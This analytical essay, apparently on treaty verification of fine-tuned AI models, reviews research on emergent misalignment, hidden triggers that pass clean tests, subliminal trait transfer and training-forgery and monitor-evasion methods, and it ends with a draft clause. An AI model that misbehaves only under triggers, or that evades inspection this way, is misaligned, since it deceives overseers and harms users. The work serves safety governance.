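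OpenAI researchers then reproduced the effect without code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, car maintenance and mathematics, and produced correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to them. Training on wrong answers in any field caused broad misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. One version of GPT-4o, trained only on bad advice about cars, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage on average than obviously wrong ones, and an inspector reading samples of the data is less likely to notice them.

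Later studies differ on how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping the training early avoided it in five of the seven affected runs and preserved at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data.

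Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on thirteen datasets, nearly all with matched harmless controls, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. If a behaviour's rate is r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, their score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the share of the remaining room for deterioration that the change used up. The average over all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of Ministral's score may reflect a general loss of ability. Qwen's immunity may be due to its unusual design, because the adapters left part of its machinery untouched. They found no clear relationship with size. Even so, the spread shows that a regulator can't test a dataset on one model and then clear it for all the others.

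A single score can also miss changes in particular behaviours. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight original questions, yet the discrimination score rose by 0.18. Training on one set of wrong mathematics also produced no misaligned answers, but the deception score rose by 0.31. Any test suite in a treaty should therefore report each behaviour separately.

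### Clean tests, hidden triggers

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report the most troubling results for a verifier in *Conditional misalignment*. They took models that looked safe on the standard questions and repeated those questions with small changes that made the prompts resemble the training data.

| Model and training | Standard questions | Questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
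| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | 0% misaligned | Up to 8.7% on the sea-themed questions reported |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for "educational" purposes | Near zero | 7.1% |

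For the insecure-code mixtures, the change was only an instruction to give the answer as Python text, and for the fish recipes it was a mention of fishing or the sea. An inspector who knows the training data can guess such triggers, but one who has only the model would have to find them by chance. The fourth row qualifies a more hopeful result from Wang and colleagues, in which about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment on their tests. Extra training helps, since 0.41 per cent is far below 25, but a clean result on standard questions doesn't show that the problem has gone.

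The last row is relevant to conditions about intent. Betley and colleagues suspected that the educational data was harmless because the requests gave the model an innocent reason for writing flawed code. If so, the result depends on the intent that the examples imply, and the developer's intent has no effect. A careless company that trains on buggy code would get the same model as a malicious one. An inspector who read only the answers could not tell the educational dataset from the original, because the answers are identical. The innocent framing did not fully protect GPT-4.1, although GPT-4o trained on the same data had a rate of only 0.3 per cent.

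### Data that passes inspection

A rule permitting only data that contains nothing wrong would not rule out added harm, because training on such data can still make a model misaligned. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, tested this on four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on 1,000 questions and answers that were appropriate in their own setting, and used another model to filter out any that weren't. One set recommended choosing animals by sex in livestock breeding, which is normal practice. On 1,000 questions about fairness between men and women, 0.6 to 3.4 per cent of answers were misaligned before this training, depending on the model, and 29.2 to 51.1 per cent were misaligned after it.

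In a second experiment, the training data encouraged scientists to keep and share research data. After training, the models gave bad advice about app users' private data 11.9 to 31.2 per cent of the time, up from at most 2.4 per cent. General safety tests barely detected either change, and the rate on the standard questions for emergent misalignment never exceeded 2 per cent. Adding general safety examples to the training data did not reliably help, but adding examples from the affected subject did.

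The researchers built both the training data and the questions to provoke this effect, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary fine-tuning. However, they also found the effect in an existing public dataset. The result weakens the case for an annex of permitted data. "Advice on animal breeding" would be an obvious entry, and a developer could comply with it and still produce a model that discriminates against women. The annex remains useful for keeping out data that teaches dangerous skills, but it can't guarantee how the resulting model will behave.

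### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Subliminal learning is a stranger case, because the data has no visible connection with the trait at all. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025. The procedure, as Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) recount it in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, has four steps:

1. The experimenter tells a "teacher" model that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues short lists of random-looking numbers.
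3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. A "student", which starts from the same base model, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about owls.

When asked for its favourite animal, the student model often answers "owl". Cloud and colleagues also found that a misaligned teacher model could pass its misalignment on to a student.

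The outcome depends on how the developer trains the student. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same set of about 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. After full fine-tuning, the student named the cat 3 per cent of the time. With the smallest possible adapter, it did so 87 per cent of the time. They chose the training speed that gave the strongest effect for each method, so these figures show what can happen, not what usually happens. Even so, a drafter can't predict the result from a condition on the data alone, or assume that a smaller adapter means a smaller change in behaviour.

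Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They found that the effect peaked at an intermediate adapter size and vanished with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues attribute the peak to training speeds that Nief and colleagues did not adjust for each size, and they got full fine-tuning to transmit the trait by using far more data. Nief and colleagues also showed that the effect is fragile. One student model with a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training, but in only 12.9 per cent when there was no instruction. This is reassuring about ordinary use but less so about inspection, because a verifier who left out that instruction would have missed most of the effect.

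The usual explanations assume that the teacher and student share a base model, and transfer between different models is generally weak. In a related experiment, the teacher answered ordinary questions and a judge removed every answer it flagged as hinting at the trait. The remaining answers also influenced other kinds of model, but later investigators found traces of the trait in them that people and language models could often spot by reading.

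A treaty should require developers to record where data came from as well as what it contains. Data described as "lists of numbers" would pass any check on content. If the developer also has to name the model that generated the lists, an inspector can at least ask whether that model had a problem that the new model could have inherited.

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some models could contain hidden behaviour that no feasible test would detect.

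### Looking inside both models

If testing the outputs isn't enough, a verifier might compare the model's internals before and after a change. Wang and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They ran both versions on the same prompts and ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active each had become. They then strengthened each of the top 1,000 in the original model to see which caused bad behaviour. This narrowed the list to ten, including one they called a "toxic persona". Weakening that feature in the misaligned fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

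The toxic persona feature was active in every misaligned model examined, and it sometimes signaled misalignment before the ordinary tests did. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) improves the comparison by adding a third model, fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field. Features that shift in both fine-tuned models cancel out, leaving those associated with the harmful data.

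There is some evidence that the warning signs exist before fine-tuning starts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant pattern from a model that is not yet misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards. A developer could perhaps file such a pattern with the baseline so that an inspector could look for it in later versions.

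But the method finds what researchers already know to look for. Wang and colleagues started with misbehaving models and prompts that elicited the misbehavior. A new skill in chemistry need not involve a toxic persona, and a conditional behavior may leave the feature inactive until its trigger appears. *An Emergent Mirage* also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs. A marked rise in a known bad feature is a good reason to demand a report, but the absence of a rise is weak evidence that the change was harmless.

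### Safety cases and weak models

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can draw on facts unrelated to the weights, such as filters, staff who monitor requests, or a short list of approved customers. It is therefore a sensible basis for deciding whether a company may offer a model in a particular way, but a poor one for exempting a change from reporting, because the argument no longer holds if somebody copies the weights and runs them without the filters. Barnett and Thiergart point out that current safety cases rest on evaluations, so they have the same difficulty with upper bounds. A committee could still read a safety case when deciding on an important model, much as American regulators read applications for weakened pathogens.

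The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous is more promising. Testers then claim only that the highest value of h for M₁ is below some level that matters, without comparing it with the baseline. They can support this by showing that the model fails at easier tasks on which any dangerous task depends. If the model can't keep track of a five-step recipe after serious efforts to help it, including further training, it is unlikely to guide someone through a fifty-step laboratory procedure.

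For very small general-purpose models, this argument is strong enough to justify an exemption today. A regulator could make the judgement once and write it as a limit on size and total training compute, as the EPA did with its limits for polymers. The argument gets weaker as models approach the dangerous level, because the conclusion then depends on how hard the testers tried. It also doesn't suit specialised models, since one trained on genomes may be useless at conversation and still be good at predicting which viruses spread. A model's weakness also matters only for harms that require skill. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, a model with 4 billion parameters showed one of the largest increases in deception.

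### Proofs about every input

Mathematicians routinely prove statements about infinitely many cases, so "every input" is not hopeless in principle. Take a network with a single neuron that computes

y = max(0, a − b), where a and b lie between 0 and 1.

The output can never exceed 1, because a is at most 1 and b is at least 0. This reasoning covers every possible input without any testing. If fine-tuning changes the formula to max(0, 1.2a − b), the same reasoning gives a maximum of 1.2, which proves that the change raised the maximum.

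Computer scientists have software that does this for small networks. Each neuron of this kind can be on or off, so a network with k of them has up to 2ᵏ combinations. With 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The software can avoid checking them one by one, but the work still grows very quickly, and a large language model has at least hundreds of thousands of neurons. Someone also has to write the property as a formula, and faster computers wouldn't help with that. "The output stays below 1" can be written as a formula, but nobody has one for "the output would not help a person make a weapon".

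Proof is possible for a narrow group of changes that don't affect what the model computes, and so can't make it meaningfully more dangerous. Examples are saving the weights in a different format and reordering the neurons within a layer. Merging an adapter into the original weights also qualifies, apart from small rounding differences, if the declared baseline already included the adapter. A treaty can exempt these operations by name, and an inspector can check a claimed exemption by repeating the operation and comparing the files. Quantisation doesn't qualify, because its coarser rounding can change the model's answers.

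### Harm as an extra trigger

It is easier to show that a change to a model added harm than to show that it added none. Suppose a researcher discovers that a fine-tuned model gives usable instructions for a weapon when asked in a certain format. The researcher can hand over the prompt, the settings and the hash of the weights, and the verifier can run the same prompt on both versions. If the baseline refuses and the new version answers, little is left to dispute. A developer who reports 3,000 clean trials can also hand over the records, but another party can always ask about a prompt that was not tested. *What Lies Beyond Perception* develops this into a general theory, building on earlier work by Mahran, who concluded that a judge comparing two things can certify that they differ but not that they are the same.

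A treaty therefore cannot exempt a change on the ground that it adds no harm, but it can use evidence of harm to require a report. It could require a party to report any change, even an otherwise exempt one, if the party knows of a repeatable test in which the new version is more dangerous than the baseline. The finding could come from the developer, the verifier or an outsider, and the developer's intent would not matter. Some of the evidence would itself be dangerous, so the treaty should let a small group with security clearance examine it instead of requiring publication.

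Models answer partly at random, so the text also needs a standard for what counts as a difference. Suppose the new version gives 12 harmful answers in 3,000 trials and the baseline gives 2. If the two were equally dangerous, a split at least this lopsided against the new version would happen about 0.65 per cent of the time. But a verifier who ran 100 independent tests and treated any result this unlikely as a real difference would raise at least one false alarm nearly half the time. Requiring the result to recur in a second set of trials would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 0.4 per cent.

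Like a test condition in an exemption, a harm trigger must come with a duty to run listed tests and keep the results. It can't replace the other triggers, because it covers only harms that somebody has found. Drafters should make sure "no harmful finding" doesn't become an exemption in practice, because an inspector short of time will be tempted to treat it as one.

### What biology has that AI lacks

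Biologists can't reliably predict the effect of every genetic change either, so the version of paragraph 15(c) that defined modification by its result would have faced much the same problem. No experiment proves that a weakened strain is harmless in every patient. The comparison with fine-tuning is an inference, but the two cases seem to differ in what experts already agree on.

Biologists have lists of organisms and toxins known to cause serious disease, and for many of these they know which genes are responsible. They also have accepted standard laboratory tests, called assays. Testing a weakened plague strain on mice is informative because researchers have long experience of how the disease in mice relates to the disease in people. Because bacteria can behave differently in a flask and in a host, scientists also test them in animals. Plague bacteria have no counterpart to a model that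 behaves harmfully only when a prompt mentions a certain topic, such as fishing.

There is no agreed list of dangerous changes to the weights of fine-tuned models, and the closest equivalent to an assay is a fixed set of questions. Developers can measure a model's scores on those questions very precisely, but they lack a long record of which scores were associated with harm once people used the model. A committee that demanded as much evidence as the American programme does for weakened pathogens would probably have to refuse most fine-tuned models today.

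## Checking declarations and finding undeclared changes

Checking a declared change and finding an undeclared one require different tools, and for fine-tuning, checking is much easier. If a developer declares that it fine-tuned a listed model on 10 million tokens of customer-service conversations, an inspector can ask for the records and test whether they are true. If the developer declares nothing, the inspector must first discover that training took place.

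### Re-running a declared change

The main way to confirm a declaration is to repeat some of the training and see whether it gives the same result. Scher and Thiergart and Baker and colleagues both describe versions of this method. For a fine-tuning run, it could work like this:

1. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at regular intervals. It also keeps the training code, the data in the order used, the settings, and the random seed (the number from which the software generates its random choices).
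2. The developer gives the verifier hashes of these files and an estimate of the compute. After that, it can't alter the records without changing the hashes.
3. The verifier picks segments of the run at random, each stretching from one checkpoint to the next.
4. On computers that both sides trust, the verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, repeats the training, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.
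5. If the two differ by more than an agreed tolerance, the verifier asks the developer to explain.

Researchers designed this method for very large runs that would take too much compute to repeat in full. At half of peak speed, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about 5,600 H100-hours, so re-running 5 per cent of it takes about 280. The example run of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP takes only 2.4 H100-hours, so the verifier can repeat all of it.

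Re-running only a sample of a training run's segments can miss a forgery. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer could join the records of two different runs, and every segment would then reproduce correctly except the one containing the join. If the run has 100 segments and the verifier re-runs five, it misses the join 95 per cent of the time. Applying a test that takes little compute to every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the size of the weight changes, would help. If the run is small, the verifier can avoid the problem by repeating all of it from the declared baseline.

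A developer might also submit "training" code that copies in finished weights hidden in the data. Baker and colleagues would require the code to come in standard parts, so that the verifier can substitute its own version of the part that calculates the weight corrections. They also recommend defences from earlier work by Choi and colleagues: random starting weights, a random data order, and a check that each checkpoint has partly memorised the data it has just seen. Fine-tuning can't start from random weights, but the baseline's hash fixes the starting point instead. The data order can't be randomised in reinforcement learning when the model generates its own data during training. Researchers have done few experiments on any of these defences, and someone may find an attack that defeats them all.

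### Why the weights may not match exactly

Even an honest developer's training run may not reproduce exactly, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. For example, a machine that keeps three significant figures rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between chip models or between two runs on the same chip. Each training step builds on the last, so the differences can grow.

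The same training procedure produces different, equally valid weights from different random starting points. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking the integrity of training, therefore tests whether a result looks like the product of a genuine run. For fine-tuning, saved checkpoints and a recorded seed remove most of this variation, but it could return if a developer trained an adapter from random values and lost the seed.

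So the verifier has to accept some difference. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training that a customer has paid someone else to do, replays randomly chosen parts of a run and accepts results within a boundary set by experiment. Baker and colleagues report that in some of Choi and colleagues' training experiments, hardware randomness was small compared with the signs of cheating. But any tolerance also allows small false declarations to go undetected. For example, a few dangerous examples in a large dataset might move the weights by less than the permitted difference. Baker and colleagues therefore claim that their methods can verify a rule covering 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it. This means the methods may not be able to verify an exemption that permits "only" listed classes of data, because that rule covers all the data.

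A successful re-run also doesn't show that the data was of a permitted kind. A developer could submit a prohibited dataset undisguised and hope that nobody notices, or disguise biological sequences as another kind of data. An inspector can compare token frequencies with those expected for the declared type of data, trace a random sample to its origin, or use another model to check the data. Baker and colleagues list all three methods and consider none reliable enough to use alone.

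### Protecting the code and data

The records needed for a re-run contain nearly everything a developer wants to keep secret. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the re-run on a small "trusted cluster". The verifier supplies and secures the chips, while the inspected party controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it. The cluster might release only "pass" or "fail".

Another option is Confidential Computing, a set of chip features that lets an agreed program work on encrypted data without showing the data to either side. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But current versions may not withstand a hostile government. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own versions and those of its competitor AMD.

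Scher and Thiergart observe that access can substitute for technology. For example, inspectors could start reading code immediately if governments let them. The time estimates below are theirs and date from November 2024.

| Method | Readiness | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors read the code and data | Possible now | Exposes secrets directly |
| Developers keep full training records | Under a year | The records need very strong protection |
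| A verifier re-runs segments | 1–5 years | Both sides must trust the same computers |
| A secure processor monitors each chip | 2–5 years | Needs new hardware in large numbers |

Work published in 2026 provides parts of this, but not a system ready for a treaty. *AIBoMGen* (2026) automatically produces the signed and hashed records of a training job that the second row requires, but its prototype handles only classification and regression on tabular and image data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a more ambitious idea, in which training can't begin until several parties have signed cryptographically, and finds that no prototype exists.

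To check declared fine-tuning, a treaty could start with records and hashes, and let inspectors re-run selected jobs on the developer's premises. This would work well between a regulator and a domestic company, but rival governments would need a trusted cluster first.

### Accounting for known chips

To find undeclared training, a verifier can start with a register of AI chips. Inspectors would match each chip's identifier to a declared location and use cameras to check that it stays there. New chips are fairly easy to add because only a few companies make the essential parts, but older ones are harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

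The verifier then has to find out what the registered chips are doing. One approach is to compare the hours they were active with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × share of peak achieved).

Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²² FLOP, and meters show that its H100s were active for 6,000 chip-hours. At half the chips' peak speed, the run would take about 5,600 of those hours. The remaining 6 per cent could easily come from an error in the assumed speed, but it is also enough for about 160 undeclared runs the size of the example. Much larger gaps can have an innocent explanation too. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP might involve 1.5 × 10²⁵.

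Sensors on individual chips are more precise, because training and ordinary use draw power in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reviews two earlier studies in which classifiers recognised training 97 and 98 per cent of the time. When the operator disguised adapter training, detection fell to 43 per cent in one study and to between 48 and 88 per cent in the other. In the second study, adding a test for each weight update restored detection to at least 98 per cent.

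Scher and Thiergart proposed that the verifier record a chip doing permitted work and later flag anything that looks different. Kimpson tested this approach on a single chip running a small language model, with a sensor clamped around its power supply. The prohibited work included full fine-tuning and adapter training. When he alternated training with ordinary use, the monitor detected all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

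This is the most encouraging result for fine-tuning so far, but it comes from one chip and a model of 168 million parameters. At the same false-alarm rate, a centre with 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. That figure is based on a single false alarm, which is too few to establish a rate, but a large centre clearly needs a much lower rate.

The method also depends on an honest reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples of permitted work that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training, run alongside ordinary use. It still recognised undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only on that would have thought it was working. Inspectors therefore need to see the code while they make the recording. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the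 disguise to beat the detector.

A power meter for the whole building would be less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one designed to detect the regular rhythm of a large training run. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise they found hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, that disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 per cent.

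But the simulation tested whether the meter could detect a run that takes 90 per cent of the centre's computing power. In every case, the normal background included four small fine-tuning runs that together used 5 per cent. The meter may therefore be useful for enforcing a high compute threshold, but the results don't show whether it could find a small modification.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring data traffic instead of power. The verifier hashes and timestamps all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, and the operator must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. This could expose an undeclared dataset going in or an undeclared adapter coming out, if the verifier covers every connection.

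### People who know about the run

Whistleblower programmes need little new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the verifier controls, all for the same length of time, so that their employer can't tell who reported something. An employee might know only that a declaration leaves out a project, but that is enough to start an investigation.

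Large AI projects are hard to keep secret because they involve hundreds of people, but fine-tuning may involve only one engineer. Baker and colleagues doubt that personnel-based checks would be reliable for small deployments of frontier models because so few people need to know about them, and the same reasoning applies to fine-tuning. I expect whistleblowers to reveal a company's policy of not declaring modifications much more often than to reveal a single secret run.

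### Testing whether one model descends from another

If a modified model appears in public, the verifier can examine the model itself. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only to a limited extent, so a descendant keeps giving some of its parent's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this overlap to identify descendants. The tester gives the same prompts to the suspect model, the alleged parent and several unrelated models. If the suspect agrees with the alleged parent significantly more often than with the closest unrelated model, the tester concludes that the suspect is a descendant.

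Suppose the suspect matches the alleged parent on 60 per cent of 500 prompts and the closest unrelated model on 50 per cent. If the two rates are independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 0.07 per cent of the time. If the tester compared the suspect with ten unrelated models, a simple correction for the extra comparisons raises that to 0.7 per cent.

The tester can choose the false-alarm rate, but even a low rate produces many false alarms in a wide search. At 1 per cent, checking one listed model against the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face would wrongly flag about 18,600. The rate of missed descendants rises with heavier fine-tuning, which leaves less resemblance to detect.

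The test requires only query access to the models, not their weights or training data, so it is a good way to catch a developer who declares the wrong parent model. It can't establish what the modification did or whether it was reportable, and it can't be used on a model that its owner never lets outsiders query.

### Checking one run in twenty

Suppose that monitored chips keep a complete log of every training run, and the verifier checks a random 5 per cent of the runs against the declarations. If a party has hidden k undeclared runs in the log and the verifier checks a share f, the chance of catching at least one is

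1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

With ten undeclared runs, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

| Share of runs checked | 1 undeclared run | 10 undeclared runs | 50 undeclared runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Random checks are therefore good at exposing repeated undeclared runs but poor at exposing a single one. The figures also assume that the inspector recognises every undeclared run it checks. If it recognised only 43 per cent, the lowest detection rate for disguised adapters, the chance of catching a party with ten undeclared runs would fall from 40 to about 20 per cent.

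The verifier must draw its sample from the chips' activity, because a list of declarations contains no undeclared runs. For the same reason, the calculation covers only monitored chips. If the party moves eight of its ten runs to hardware outside the system, the chance of catching it falls to about 10 per cent. If it moves all ten, the chance is zero even if the verifier checks every run in the log.

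### How small a hidden facility can be

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that smaller hidden facilities are harder to find, largely because their cooling equipment no longer stands out. Satellites can spot that equipment at a facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws around 10 megawatts. In the analysis they rely on, a classifier found every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. They caution that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They consider only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards.

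The table shows how long facilities of different sizes, running at half speed, would need to reach the MIRI draft's reporting threshold and its ban on post-training.

| H100-equivalents | Can outsiders find it? | Time for 10²² FLOP | Time for 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Usually, unless the owner hides it | 34 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| 1,000 | With difficulty: its cooling resembles a hospital's or hotel's | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |
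| 100 | It has no distinctive exterior | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 16 | The MIRI draft permits it without monitoring | 15 days | 146 days |

Someone could therefore break the post-training ban in a few days using a facility too small for satellites to identify reliably, and the example run would not need a facility.

These proposals mostly leave the gap open. Baker and colleagues exclude rules on small-scale compute because checking them would mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware, and would require more precise methods than they expect to have. They add that this limit could protect people from government overreach. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues leave unmonitored cost about $500,000 in 2025.

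Most fine-tuning falls below all these limits. A treaty can still require developers to declare it, and honest developers will. Catching a developer who deliberately hides it would depend on a whistleblower, a leaked file or a public release. This is much weaker verification than is possible for large runs, and a drafter should not describe the two as equivalent.

### What inspectors would learn

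Closing the gap would require more intrusive inspection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections could distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also be used for spying. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

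Daley argues that AI has a similar problem because one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check a training run, an inspector might ask about the number of chips, their connections, the network traffic and the computation being run. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites support its armed forces. A government that fears this will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty can then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the original fear of exposure.

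Supporters of technical monitoring can reply that sensors and trusted clusters reveal much less than an inspector would see. Daley agrees that they help, and wants designers to measure what each method leaks. But he warns that even narrow reports can reveal a laboratory's schedule when an adversary combines them with satellite images and hiring records. Kimpson's monitor, for example, detects training within three seconds, so it also records when a laboratory starts and stops its experiments.

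Giving inspectors access may be worthwhile for large runs, because there are few facilities and a violation would matter a great deal. It does not seem worthwhile for small fine-tuning runs. Inspectors would need access to far more places, including many with no connection to dangerous work, and a cheat could still use a computer they didn't know about.

Timing is another argument against a permanent inspector presence. Daley notes that detecting a prohibited run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Fine-tuning runs are so short that an inspector will usually be collecting evidence about a run that has already finished. Well-kept records provide that evidence nearly as well as a permanent presence, and expose less information. A treaty could therefore limit routine access to hashes, logs and compute totals, and let inspectors demand the code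 and data only when a sensor, a document or an employee points to a particular run.

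## A draft definition tested on eight modifications

The clause below turns the preceding findings into treaty language. It is an illustration, and no government or research group has proposed it. A "declared model" is one that a developer has filed with the verifier.

1. Baseline. The baseline is the first version of a model that its developer files. The filing contains a hash of the weights, the tools and types of input and output that the model is trained to use, and its results on the tests in Annex B.
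2. Compute. A party shall declare a model derived from a baseline once the training in its ancestry, since the baseline or the last declaration, reaches 10²¹ FLOP. The total counts each run once and includes the compute used to generate training data.
3. Listed changes. However little compute was used, a party shall also declare any model made from a declared model or its descendants by further training, merging, quantisation or distillation, unless paragraph 4 exempts it. Declarations are due within 14 days of first running the model.
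4. Exemption. A change listed in paragraph 3 is exempt from that paragraph only if all these conditions hold:
   - (a) all training data since the last declaration belongs to the classes in Annex A, and the developer has recorded its source;
   - (b) the training covers only tools and types of input and output already on file;
   - (c) the new version scores within the Annex B limits, measured against the baseline, at the first attempt;
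   - (d) the developer keeps the parent's hash, the running compute total, and the data and test records.
5. Harm. A party that learns of a repeatable test in which a derived model, or a declared model with new prompts or tools, gives more dangerous answers than the baseline shall report it within 14 days, even if no other paragraph requires a declaration.

Paragraph 1 fixes one starting point for comparison, so a developer can't move far from it unreported through a series of small changes. Paragraph 2 covers large training efforts by any method, listed or not. Paragraph 3 covers small runs, which can remove a model's refusals with far less compute than any workable threshold. Paragraph 4 exempts routine work based on facts an inspector can check. It doesn't use claims that a change is harmless, because nobody can verify such a claim for a learned system. Paragraph 5 relies on evidence that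 a change did add harm, which a verifier can check.

Condition (a) of the exemption concerns what the model could have learned. It requires the data's source because data that looks harmless can carry traits from the model that wrote it. Condition (b) identifies developers who openly extend a model. Condition (c) allows only one attempt because an unsafe version may eventually pass by luck if it is tried repeatedly. Condition (d) lets the inspector quickly check whether the developer has a file, without which there is no exemption.

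### The eight cases

All eight cases start from the open 70-billion-parameter model used in earlier examples, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its developer released the weights before the treaty came into force and has since declared the model. A different organisation makes each change and puts the result on the EU market. The details are invented, and the compute figures follow from the earlier formulas, where N is 70 billion.

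| Case | What the developer does | Compute added (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hospital adapter | Trains an adapter on 20 million tokens of discharge summaries, three times through | 4N × 60 million = 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2. Continued pre-training | Trains the whole model on 238 billion tokens of new general text | 6N × 238 billion = 10²³ |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | Has the model write 80 million tokens while practising with a search engine, then trains on all of them | 8N × 80 million = 4.5 × 10¹⁹ |
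| 4. Quantisation | Rounds the weights from 16 bits to 4 | No training |
| 5. Merge | Averages two declared descendants, each with 6 × 10²¹ FLOP of its own training | 2N = 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 6. Distillation | Has the model write 100 billion tokens, then trains a new 8-billion-parameter model on them | 1.4 × 10²² + 4.8 × 10²¹ = 1.9 × 10²² |
| 7. Prompt and tools | Writes new instructions and connects a code interpreter | No training |
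| 8. Twelve runs | Trains twelve times in a row, on 2.1 billion tokens each time | 12 × 9 × 10²⁰ = 1.1 × 10²² |

The next table shows the result under each text and the condition that decides it.

| Case | Model clause | EU one-third rule | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hospital adapter (1.7 × 10¹⁹) | Exempt, if Annex A lists clinical notes and the adapter passes the tests | No duties: 0.0003% of the original's compute | No report: below 10²² |
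| 2. Continued pre-training (10²³) | Declare: above 10²¹ | No duties at 1.6%, unless the original's compute is unknown | Report and approval: above 10²², and exactly at the ban |
| 3. Reinforcement learning (4.5 × 10¹⁹) | Declare: the search engine is not on file | No duties: 0.0007% | No report: below 10²² |
| 4. Quantisation (none) | Exempt, if it passes the tests | No training compute to compare | No report; silent on whether this is training |
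| 5. Merge (1.4 × 10¹¹) | Exempt, if it passes the tests | Silent on which parent is the original | Silent on merging |
| 6. Distillation (1.9 × 10²²) | Declare: above 10²¹ | No duties: 0.3% of the parent's compute | Silent on whether writing the data counts, which decides the case |
| 7. Prompt and tools (none) | No declaration: no listed change | No training compute to compare | No report: the weights are unchanged |
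| 8. Twelve runs (1.1 × 10²²) | Six declarations: the running total passes 10²¹ on every second run | No duties at 0.17% in total; silent on adding runs | No report: each run is below 10²²; silent on adding runs |

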